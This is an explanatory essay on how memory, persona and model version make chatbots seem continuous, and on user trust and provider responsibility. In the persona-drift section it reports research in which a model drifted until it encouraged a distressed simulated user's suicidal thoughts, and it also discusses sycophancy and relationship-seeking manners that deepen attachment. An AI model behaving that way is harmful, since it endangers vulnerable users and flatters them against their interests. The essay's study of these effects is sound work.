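# Chatbots Designed to Seem Continuous: User Trust, Company Control and Responsibility

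## Trust, reliance and the appearance of a continuing chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. Most widely used chatbots run on large language models, statistical models that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing writing. Many now also have cross-session memory, which means that the company running the chatbot stores information from one conversation, or session, and gives it to the model in later ones. The chatbot also presents a persona, which includes a name, a tone, a character and apparent opinions. Memory and a steady persona together produce continuity, the appearance that a user is talking to the same chatbot from one conversation to the next and that it knows them.

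Suppose a woman tells a chatbot on Monday that she has lost her job. She uses it to go through her redundancy letter, then closes the app. On Thursday she opens a new session to look for a cheap recipe, and the chatbot asks how she is coping before giving her one.

She will probably expect it to know about the job next week too. She may also expect the same warm tone, discretion about what she typed on Monday, and a correct answer if she asks when she must claim unemployment benefit. She may start to feel that it is on her side. These expectations all seem to be directed at the assistant that asked the question. But it asked because a company had built software that saved a note of Monday's session and gave it to a model on Thursday. That company can delete the note, change the tone or close the service. She may therefore not know whom she is depending on, as she would if a friend had phoned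 on Thursday.

### Reliance and trust

To rely on something or someone is to act on the expectation that it will work or that they will behave in a certain way. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that a person who trusts also depends on another's good will, and so is vulnerable to the limits of that good will. Her example of reliance without trust is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, his neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them, because he did not keep his routine for their sake.

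Baier wrote that people who trust can be betrayed "or at least let down", which allows for failures of trust less serious than betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* uses this wording to correct later philosophers, who often took Baier to mean that every breach of trust is a betrayal. The middle category, being let down, is useful for chatbots. For example, the note about the lost job might disappear, and the following week the assistant might ask the woman how things are at the office. She may well feel let down if she had taken Thursday's question as a sign of concern, but if she had been using the assistant as a notebook, it would simply be faulty. Betrayal would fit better if she learned that the company had used Monday's conversation to show her advertisements for high-interest loans.

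Some users already talk about trusting AI as they would a friend, rather than relying on it as they would a clock. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center in the United States, one respondent wrote, "AI is my only real buddy that won't betray me." Another wrote that AI does not care about its users, "though it is good at making me feel like it does".

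Baier also noticed that people can keep relying on someone after they stop trusting them, and that reliance and trust can mix. After a poisoning scare, customers may keep buying food from the local shop because they have no other. They can rely on the shopkeeper to keep poisoners out to protect profits, and they can also trust the shopkeeper to want them unharmed, at least while that doesn't reduce profits. Similarly, users can reasonably expect a chatbot company to avoid scandals that would drive them away, even if they don't believe in its good will.

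On Baier's account, trusting someone usually means trusting them *with* something and leaving them some discretion in looking after it. Someone who confides a trouble to a friend expects sympathy and confidentiality, but usually does not expect the friend to step in and fix it. Friends pick up such limits from ordinary social cues. The woman in the example has entrusted the news of her job loss to somebody, but she has few cues about how long they will keep it or what else they may do with it. Possibly no one at the company knows that she, in particular, trusts them. Baier allowed that people can receive trust without knowing it, but she thought that proper trust should survive both sides becoming aware of it, and that the trusted party should have had a chance to accept or decline it.

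### Appropriate reliance

Engineers came to the subject through accidents. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. It also describes paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. The paper defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. This definition of trust is wider than Baier's, since an operator can trust an autopilot in this sense without crediting it with good will.

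Lee and See emphasize calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, as on the *Royal Majesty*, and too little leads to disuse, as in the paper mills. Reliance is appropriate when it follows the system's capabilities.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts every answer acts on 20 wrong ones, which is over-reliance, or relying on a chatbot more than its accuracy warrants. A user who rejects every answer avoids the 20 errors but also loses 80 correct answers. Knowing that the chatbot is 80% accurate would not help either user identify the wrong answers. Now suppose that 50 of the questions concerned cooking and household matters, with 2 errors, and 50 concerned employment law, with 18. A user who knows this can accept the household answers and check the legal ones against a reliable source,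 which takes half as much checking as verifying every answer and catches 18 of the 20 errors. Lee and See use the term "specificity" to describe how trust can attach to particular functions of a system rather than to the whole. The stakes also matter, because a wrong cooking time spoils a dinner, while a wrong deadline for a benefit claim could cost a month's rent.

Continuity makes this kind of discrimination harder. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) points out that factory operators learn what a machine can do through training, certification and repeated checks of its performance. Chatbot users mostly have to judge from the conversation, and the paper argues that fluency, apparent empathy and consistent, prompt replies raise trust whether or not the answers are reliable. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. Still, the mechanism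 is easy to see in the Monday and Thursday case, where the remembered job loss is evidence that the chatbot's memory works but not that it is reliable on employment law.

People who trust a chatbot more may not check it less, although much of the research on calibration assumes they do. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students, and found almost no correlation between general trust in a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (r = 0.01, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). While 67% reported checking before they acted, only 37% agreed that they generally trusted the answers. The study measured each attitude and habit with a single question, and people may overstate how diligently they check, so it could have missed a weak link. Still, the result is a good reason to measure trust and reliance separately,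 because making users more sceptical of a chatbot may not change how often they check its answers.

### Accuracy, character and company

When the woman says that she trusts her assistant, she could mean the accuracy of its answers, the apparent character that asked how she was, or the company that stores her words. A persona presents all three under one name and in one voice, which makes them easy to confuse. But she may have good reason to trust one and not another. A warm persona can give wrong advice about benefits, and a company that is careless with private conversations can offer a model that gives excellent answers.

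The Elon University survey covered "AI companion users", a group that the Imagining the Digital Future Center defined broadly. Of these users, 46% had complete or a lot of trust in the information and advice they got from AI, and 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being, which is a belief about its character. Only 31% had the same high level of trust that their conversations were private and confidential, which depends on the company. The questions differ in form, so the percentages are not a strict ranking, but clearly many people who value a chatbot's advice are unsure who else may see what they write to it.

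The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that gathers public views on AI around the world, ran surveys from March to August 2025. Its report, *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, found that half of respondents trusted their chatbot to act in their best interest, yet respondents rated AI companies as less trustworthy than traditional corporations. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about six in ten lacked confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

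A user can consistently think a chatbot accurate and its maker untrustworthy, just as one can buy a good car from a firm one dislikes. Distrust of the company is harder to reconcile with expecting the chatbot to act in one's *best interest*, because the company decides what the chatbot is for. Gulati and Oliver propose that users think of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose objectives come from the organisation that deploys it. This comparison overstates the conflict where a company earns its money by giving customers useful answers, but it correctly traces the chatbot's objectives to the company. Workplace research that Lee and See review found that employees' trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depends on its support and fairness. An employee can judge the supervisor as a separate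 person who might resist a bad instruction from above. A user has much less reason to expect such resistance from a chatbot's persona, since the company can rewrite it.

"The company" may be more than one firm. The developer trains the underlying model, and the provider (some laws call it the operator) offers the chatbot to users. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while Microsoft has provided its Copilot assistant using OpenAI's models. The user agrees to the provider's terms and usually sees only its brand, but much of the chatbot's character and accuracy may come from a developer the user has no dealings with.

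### From ELIZA to assistants with memory

People credited chatbots with understanding long before any chatbot could remember them. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords in what the user typed and replied with a reworded question or a prompt to go on. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months and knew what it was, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. ELIZA stored nothing about her between conversations, so whatever she felt towards it came from the exchange itself.

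Replika, which the company Luka released in 2017, is a companion chatbot, a type of chatbot that companies build or sell for an ongoing personal relationship. Users name their Replika, shape its personality and return to it over months or years. In *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) list Replika and Character.AI among the platforms whose popularity has grown rapidly.

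Companies added continuity to general-purpose assistants later. ChatGPT carried nothing over between sessions when OpenAI released it in November 2022. OpenAI started testing memory across sessions in February 2024 and in April 2025 let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations more generally. Google and Anthropic have also added memory to their assistants. A person who had only wanted help with spreadsheets could now find the assistant referring to a divorce or an illness they had mentioned weeks before.

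### How many people use chatbots this way

Estimates of how many people use chatbots as companions vary widely, mostly because surveys count different things. About half of US adults used chatbots in Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 20% of adults used them for medical advice, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Elon University's survey, three months later, classed 27% of adult internet users as AI companion users, but its definition included anyone who had used a language model for amusement, as 66% of the group had. Only 38% of the group had asked for advice on personal matters, and 20% had turned to AI when lonely. Those are roughly 10% and 5% of all adult internet users, close to Pew's 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship.

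The UK government's AI Security Institute asked 2,028 people in Britain about their use of AI for companionship, emotional support and social interaction. One in three had used it for at least one of these, according to eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025), with nearly 10% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Nearly six in ten of the uses involved general-purpose assistants, so counting only companion apps would miss most of the activity. Companion apps can still matter intensely to their users. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes spikes of negative posts in a Character.AI forum during service outages, with some users reporting symptoms of withdrawal.

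*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier on average. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, whether AI had affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

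Even on the narrow American figures, millions of adults bring to chatbots the kind of trouble that the woman brought on Monday. The provider chose to build the memory and manner that let its assistant ask after her on Thursday, and it may gain if she comes back. Baier (1994), in *The possibility of sustaining trust*, thought it uncontroversial that betraying trust one has encouraged is a grave moral wrong. It is less obvious whether that judgement applies to a company whose product encouraged the trust, what would count as betrayal when the user trusts a persona, and what the company owes that user.

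## How memory, persona and model version make a chatbot seem the same

The language model that answers the woman on Thursday retains nothing from her conversation on Monday. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training and which her conversations do not change. The chatbot's software gives the model a text, called the prompt, and the model produces a reply. The model keeps nothing between replies, even within a session, so the software has to send the whole conversation again at every turn, as Natangelo explains in *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025).

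A chatbot's memory, persona and model version therefore together make it seem like the same assistant over time, and the provider can change each one separately. The model version is the particular model that answers, and it determines what the chatbot does with its memory and persona.

### Memory

The documentation of Rikka, a small chat app, describes a simple form of memory. While the user talks to the assistant, a second, cheaper model goes through the conversation and extracts facts such as a name or a dietary restriction. The app stores each fact as a separate entry and adds the relevant entries to the prompt before a new conversation. If the woman's assistant worked this way, Monday's session might leave a note like this:

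> 2 March 2026: User has lost her job. Asked for help with her redundancy letter. Seems worried about money.

Real notes can be even shorter. EmoBay's *Transparency* (2026), a disclosure by a small companion app, gives "Has finals in January" as an example. The woman's note leaves out the terms of her letter and almost everything she wrote. Its last sentence is a guess by the extracting model, but on Thursday the answering model will receive it in the same form as the facts.

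The software then has to choose what to pass to the model, because the model's context window limits how much a prompt can hold. Gemini 3, Google's model, has a window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), but Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, notes that one person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google calls selecting and condensing the useful parts "context packing".

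To choose passages, the software commonly uses a model that turns each stored passage and the user's new message into a vector, or list of numbers. The model is trained to give similar vectors to texts of similar meaning. The software then scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between its vector *m* and the message's vector *q*, which is *q·m* / (|*q*| |*m*|). A score near 1 means the texts are close in meaning, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. Suppose the woman's request for a cheap recipe scores 0.7 against an old note that she is vegetarian and 0.3 against the note about her job. If the software passes on only notes that score above 0.5, the chatbot gives her a vegetarian recipe but doesn't ask how she is coping.

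So whether the question appears depends on the kind of memory the provider has built. Saved facts, like the note above, are separate entries that don't change until someone edits them. A searchable chat history keeps the conversations themselves, so the software can find the exact notice period in her letter, but only if something prompts it to search. A running summary condenses many conversations into one text, which the provider keeps updating and can put into every prompt, whatever the topic. It is the most likely of the three to make a chatbot mention a job loss in reply to a question about dinner, but it also loses detail.

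With the note included, Thursday's prompt might contain the following.

| Part of the prompt | Where it comes from | Illustrative text |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The provider | You are a warm and helpful assistant. Use what you know about the user when it is relevant. |
| Style setting | The woman, months ago | Friendly tone, short answers. |
| Memory | A model, on Monday | User has lost her job. Asked for help with her redundancy letter. Seems worried about money. |
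| Date | The software | Thursday 5 March 2026 |
| New message | The woman | What can I cook tonight that's cheap? |

She sees only the last row in the chat window, but the model receives every row as one text. With that information, a warm assistant would naturally ask how she is before suggesting lentils.

### How the main products do it

OpenAI has moved from saved facts towards running summaries. *Dreaming*, the company's 2026 announcement, explains that ChatGPT's original saved memories depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. The background process behind the April 2025 update, which OpenAI calls dreaming, writes memories from past chats without being asked. The 2026 version also revises them as time passes, so a note that a user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. The woman's job loss could similarly be recorded later as something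 that happened in the spring. *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page, adds that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, and that the summary it shows users may omit details it can still use.

Anthropic used to summarise a user's chats with its assistant, Claude, once every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a newer system in which Claude writes short topic files during the chat, so Monday's news would be available in a new session that same evening. Users on paid plans can also ask Claude to search old conversations, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude would probably save the woman's job loss, since it stores professional context. By default it does not store sensitive matters such as health, so if she had also mentioned depression, Thursday's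 session would start without that information unless she had changed the setting.

Gemini can use information that its user never typed into it. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), it draws on past chats and saved instructions. Users who opt in can also connect services such as Gmail and Google Photos. An email from her employer could then be enough for Gemini to refer to the redundancy.

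Replika, a companion chatbot, shows users some memories in a tab and keeps others in what Replika calls a deeper system, which draws on patterns in the whole conversation history. When a user upvotes a reply that uses a memory correctly, that memory gets stronger. Replika's App Store listing also advertises "proactive check-ins", so the woman might have received a question on Thursday in this app without opening a session.

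### Forgotten and mistaken memories

Memory can fail at any step. The extracting model may not save a fact, or the software may save it and then not select it when it matters. In Natangelo's example, a user mentions a food allergy in the first session and the system saves it, but does not bring it up when the user plans meals in the fifth.

Wrong memories are harder for a user to notice than missing ones, because a personal detail stated confidently looks like evidence that the system works. Venkatachary lists several kinds of error that Google has seen or expects. Gemini may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left, or wrongly infer that someone loves heavy metal because they bought concert tickets for a brother. It may also recommend a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak. In the steakhouse example, the system may have stored the correction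 but not included it in the prompt.

Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the scores OpenAI published from its own memory tests for 2025 and 2026. Recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and following the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Accuracy on questions whose right answer changes with time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. OpenAI wrote the test questions to require memory, and most ordinary chats don't, so these are not error rates for ordinary chats. But failures are still common when memory matters, and an assistant that gets a quarter of time-sensitive questions wrong is unreliable for tracking something like the deadline for a benefit claim.

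For *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions*, Danisan (2026) interviewed 12 users of ChatGPT and Character.AI. They often felt unrecognised when a chatbot forgot something important to them, and worked to restore the connection themselves.

### Persona

A newly trained language model has no single character. It has learned to continue any kind of text, so it can produce a pirate's words as readily as a doctor's. Developers then train it further to produce what one character, a helpful AI assistant, would say. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for that character inside three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026). They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. They averaged the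 activations for each role and for the model's default behaviour.

The Assistant Axis is a direction in the space of a model's activations, calculated by taking the default average and subtracting the average across the roles that the model fully played. Projecting a reply's activations onto the axis measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment. Adding to the activations along the axis made the models hold to the assistant character, while subtracting made them more likely to claim to be someone else. Lu and colleagues suggest that training only loosely tethers a model to its character.

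The provider also shapes the character through system instructions, which sit at the top of every prompt. Users can often adjust the character too. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 participants sliders for eight traits, such as vibrancy and subservience. With each message, the software wrote the current settings into the prompt, along with a definition of each point on the scale. The underlying model, GPT-4.1, stayed the same. On Thursday, part of the warmth the woman hears comes from the model's training, part from a paragraph the provider wrote for all its users, and part perhaps from an option she picked herself and has forgotten.

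### Persona drift

A persona can also gradually move away from the character the provider specified, even while the instructions stay the same. Researchers call this persona drift. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a 2024 experiment found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other.

Lu and colleagues found that their models stayed in character when answering coding and how-to questions, but reliably drifted out of it when users disclosed emotions or asked about the model's own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting how far the activations could move along the axis reduced such replies without making the models less capable. On this evidence, Monday's conversation was riskier than Thursday's, and the persona is least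 stable in the conversations of people who want a steady companion to confide in.

Newer and larger models drift too. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a 1,242-turn programming session at 12 points, gave each copy to 23 models, and asked questions such as which programming language the model liked best. They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. A separate model scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). On the main set of five questions, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler. One model, for example, said after the filler that it had no preference, but chose Python after the real session.

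A chatbot that says it likes Python is harmless, and some users would prefer it. The result still matters for continuity because the same product describes itself differently depending on what came before. The drift was often present at the first point measured, although the usual definition implies that it builds up slowly. It also persisted after compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a long session with a summary. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the drift did not come from growing familiarity with one user. One short exchange restating the intended behaviour restored the persona in nearly all the models tested, though control exchanges suggested that part of this effect came simply from the interruption.

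Asking a chatbot whether it has changed is a poor test. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) instructed seven models to play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms and ran 1,370 conversations of 18 turns each. The models' descriptions of themselves stayed highly stable, but observers' ratings showed that the assigned persona tended to fade from their behaviour. The models were simulating people rather than acting as assistants, but a companion chatbot could easily do the same and keep calling itself playful as its replies become flatter.

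### Model version

A chatbot's name often covers several models, and the provider replaces them every few months. The chatbot's notes about the user remain when a model is replaced because they are stored outside it. Gemini users can switch models from a menu, and Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* states that the user's personal context works with all of them.

The switch can also happen within a conversation, without the user choosing it. A router is software that selects which model answers each message, based on what the message contains. It might send the woman's recipe question to a small, fast model and her next question, about the deadline for claiming benefits, to a slower one that works through problems in steps. Both models receive the conversation so far, and the second tends to match the style of the earlier replies, so she may not notice the change. OpenAI added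 a router to ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Under its privacy notice, Google may use people's data to learn how to route requests to the most suitable model.

A new model version can respond differently to the same notes. Suppose one model responds to "seems worried about money" by asking how the woman is coping. Its successor, trained to be brisker, chooses cheaper ingredients and doesn't mention her job. Both responses use the note sensibly, and the memory is intact, but she may well conclude that the assistant has forgotten her or become cold. Providers do make such changes. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues report that OpenAI promised fewer emojis and less sycophancy in its release notes for GPT-5. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

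Ding and colleagues gave 23 models the same session. The average drift gap ranged from −0.15, a slight move towards the assistant persona, to +0.83, and a model's family did not predict it well. Changing the model can therefore change the character even when the text stays the same and both models come from the same company.

Replika tells users that their companion may feel different after an update because the update can include conversation data that the user and companion have not yet explored together. It advises them to keep chatting and reacting to messages, and says that after a few conversations the companion "should feel like itself once more". This may be good practical advice, since new feedback can adjust the personalisation, but it also presents a change that the company made as something for the user to repair.

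### Is the continuity real?

Natangelo, a physician at the University of Milan, argues that memory features do not make a chatbot the same interlocutor over time. They are "retrieval masked as retention", because the system stores notes outside the model and adds them back to the prompt, while the model itself is unchanged by its conversations with the user. On this view, a chatbot remains the same interlocutor only if it meets all of five conditions. It must keep important facts and place them in time, hold on to its goals, correct its errors permanently, keep a consistent voice and set of positions, and stay in its role. Natangelo argues that current designs cannot meet all five, however large the models become.

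One of the paper's invented cases illustrates the objection. A system has a note that its user has favism, an inherited condition in which certain drugs can destroy red blood cells. It suggests aspirin for a urinary infection. When the user objects, it suggests nitrofurantoin, which carries the same warning. The system had the information but did not check each suggestion against it, as a doctor who knew the patient would.

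Parts of this account are out of date. Natangelo describes systems that store what users explicitly mark and often re-insert it whether or not it is needed, whereas ChatGPT and Gemini now collect information without being asked and select from it. Better selection would prevent some of the failures, but the main objection would remain because the notes are still stored outside the model.

The best reply is that notes outside the head can count as memory. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a man with Alzheimer's disease who always relies on his notebook already believes that a museum is at the address written there, even before he looks it up. If that is right, storing information outside the model does not by itself make a chatbot's memory fake. Character doesn't require anything to happen between meetings either, since a patient person is still patient while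 asleep. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that the models' self-descriptions were stable both within and across 3,473 separate conversations, and Lu and colleagues were able to locate and measure a default assistant character. A chatbot that retains information about its user and tends to respond in the same way has some real continuity.

But the man trusts his notebook because he chose to write in it, whereas a provider's software selects what to save in the woman's file and what to retrieve from it. The assistant's stable character is also shared, since the same model answers millions of other people in much the same manner. Her assistant differs from theirs mostly by a page or two of notes and settings.

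She is most like a patient who sees a different doctor at each visit to a medical practice. Thursday's doctor has read Monday's notes, follows the practice's usual manner and can sincerely ask how she has been. The patient has good reason to value this, and is mistaken only if she thinks this doctor has been worrying about her since Monday. A background process may have rewritten the note about the woman on Wednesday night, but that is more like updating a patient's file than worrying about her.

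A provider could therefore truthfully tell her that its assistant used Monday's note about her job in today's reply, but it could not truthfully have the assistant say it had been thinking about her. It could promise to keep her saved notes when it changes models, but it would have little basis for promising that the assistant will respond to them as before unless it had run the same notes and messages through both versions and compared the replies.

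Companies' claims vary in how well they meet this standard. OpenAI's help page accurately states that memory does not retain every detail of every conversation. Mistral AI, the French developer of the assistant Le Chat, wrote that models would change fast, that memories "keep your assistant anchored in your context", and that the system was "Not a friend". Replika's *Is the chat history infinite* assures users that, although they can view only the past four months of chat, their companion "retains everything it has learned since the beginning". That could be literally true if "learned" covers only what the system saved and still holds. A user who has confided in a Replika for three years will probably take it to mean that nothing important has been lost, which the company has no way of knowing.

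## What experiments show about memory, trust and reliance

When the woman returns on Thursday, her assistant remembers that she has lost her job. This is also their second conversation, it is about her own troubles, and the assistant replies warmly and tends to agree with her. Any of these factors could lead her to trust it more or act on more of its advice, and in ordinary use they occur together.

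People will follow a chatbot's advice without any continuity. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) describes a large randomised trial in which up to 79% of participants followed advice from a single 20-minute conversation. The paper's own survey covered 1,343 people in seven countries who use language models for emotional support. Respondents who found their chatbot more personalised and more humanlike also trusted it more, which suggests that continuity adds to trust. But the survey can't show which came first, because someone who already trusts a chatbot will probably tell it more and so give it more to remember.

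To separate the possible causes, researchers have to randomly assign people to chatbots with or without memory or warmth. Some report the result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If *d* is 0.30, a random person from the higher-scoring group will outscore a random person from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

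### Five days with and without memory

The most direct test of memory is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. The researchers recruited people online to talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They preregistered the trial by recording their main questions and planned analyses in advance, and they analysed data from the 992 people who finished it.

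The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three chatbots. The control chatbot kept nothing between sessions. The survey chatbot started with a summary of the participant's answers to a long questionnaire about their personality, life events, work and hobbies. For the memory chatbot, a model wrote a summary after each session and merged it with the earlier ones, and the software put the result into the next day's system instructions. The summary was meant to be detailed, recording for instance that someone had fond childhood memories of eating fondue, not just that they liked it. This is a simple form of the running summary that some commercial assistants use.

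The researchers instructed the memory chatbot to work relevant details into its replies without mentioning that it had a summary, which made it subtler than an assistant that opens by asking how the user is coping. Participants still noticed the personalisation, and rated the memory chatbot as more tailored to them than the control (*d* = 0.67).

After the last session, participants took a test of over-reliance. They had to list unusual uses for a paperclip and expected to earn 10 cents for each plausible one, plus $2 if they gave 20 plausible uses and no implausible ones. They could open an AI window with 20 suggestions and copy as many as they liked. Ten were reasonable, such as resetting a router, and the researchers classed the other ten as impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. They measured over-reliance by counting the impossible suggestions each person submitted.

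The memory group submitted an average of 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the control group, a difference well within chance (*d* = 0.05). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about a quarter of a suggestion fewer to half a suggestion more. The task is a poor proxy for real advice because everyone saw the same list, regardless of what the chatbot had learned about them. A few of the uses classed as impossible are also possible. A magnetised paperclip can serve as a compass needle, so a participant who knew some physics could be scored as over-reliant.

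Memory made almost no difference to closeness either. Average ratings over the five days were 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without (*d* = 0.03). In all three groups, closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first session to the last, and ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose at nearly the same rate.

The results on disclosure are less clear. People with the memory chatbot did not report deeper or more intimate conversations than the control group. The researchers also used a model to count the pieces of personal information in participants' messages. The count grew faster in the memory group and averaged 3.34, against 3.04 in the control group, but the difference in averages narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. If the difference is real, people may tell a chatbot with memory more without noticing,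 and what they tell it goes into the summary.

By the end of the week, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Memory did not add to this. The survey group differed from the control group only in being more comfortable asking human experts (*d* = 0.29). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels like a machine, whereas one that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and so competes with human advisers. If so, the memory group should have become less comfortable with human advisers than the control group, but it did not. Memory also did not change how much people regretted what they had shared or decided.

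On two measures, the memory group was less receptive to chatbot advice than the control group. It ended the week slightly less inclined to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable (*d* = −0.23). After the first session it was also less willing to take the chatbot's advice (*d* = −0.35), although the chatbot had no memories to use yet. The likely cause is that the researchers gave both personalised chatbots, but not the control chatbot, long instructions on tailoring their replies. The trial therefore compared memory plus these instructions with neither, so some of the differences it found may have little to do with memory.

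### Why repeated use seemed to matter more

Coming back each day went with a larger change in closeness, competence and usefulness than having a chatbot that remembered. A plausible reason is that people judge an adviser mainly by the current conversation. In twenty minutes, even a chatbot with no notes from earlier sessions can respond well to a user describing a quarrel with a sister. Each such session could raise the user's opinion of the chatbot, whether or not the chatbot mentions the previous one.

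However, the trial did not randomise the number of sessions. Everyone had five, so there was no comparison group with only one. The daily topics also became more demanding, from describing an ideal relationship to planning a difficult conversation with a particular person, which could by itself produce deeper disclosure. The analysis also left out the roughly one in ten participants who dropped out, who may have liked the chatbot less.

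Because of the trial's size, its null results are also weak evidence against very small effects. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group, enough for at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.30, the smallest they considered interesting, but ended with about 330. A simple calculation shows that a comparison of two groups that size has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.10. An effect that small could matter to a company or regulator if a product has hundreds of millions of users, even though it would hardly matter to one person.

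Five days is also very short for a study of memory. By the last session the chatbot had notes on four conversations, perhaps 80 minutes of talk. We can therefore learn little from the trial about someone who has confided in a Replika for three years, and whose companion may bring up a bereavement that nobody else remembers. The trial also didn't cover failures of continuity, such as when a chatbot forgets a user's illness or its model suddenly changes. People may discover how much they had trusted the chatbot when this happens.

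### Warmth can pass for memory

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial that varied the chatbot's manner as well as its memory. The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the model more or less relationship-seeking by adjusting its activations, much as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotion, talked about itself and showed interest in the user as a friend might, while the least was formal and impersonal.

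The researchers separately gave about half the participants a chatbot with daily and weekly summaries of their earlier conversations, and instructed the chatbot to use them. Participants rated how much the chatbot seemed to remember previous conversations on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 83.6 with memory and 33.0 without. This partly addresses the concern that memory had little effect in the Google DeepMind trial because it was too subtle.

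Memory still had no detectable effect on most measures. These included participants' emotional and social health and how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot. Memory did move them 3 points on a 100-point scale towards seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and it raised their rating of how conscious AI seemed by 4.5 points. A relationship-seeking manner moved the same two ratings by 14.5 and 11 points.

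Relationship-seeking models also raised all four of the study's measures of attachment, compared with relationship-avoiding ones. Feeling understood rose by 10.3 points, and sadness at the end of the week's conversations by 6.0. Reliance rose by only 2.7. The researchers measured it by asking whether people had acted on the chatbot's advice and whether they wished they could consult it between sessions. The topic of conversation affected reliance more. People assigned to discuss emotional and personal matters scored 8.6 points higher than people assigned to debate British policy.

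Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking model rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a relationship-avoiding one. A warm manner gave people part of the impression of being known. If that holds for commercial products, switching off the memory in the woman's chatbot would not entirely remove her sense that the same assistant is there for her each time.

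Attachment and engagement peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest model put people off. Kirk and colleagues had a model score 100 chatbots released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale, and placed the typical 2025 release between neutral and that peak. Relationship-seeking models' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, while sadness at parting grew. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking rather than a relationship-avoiding model, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

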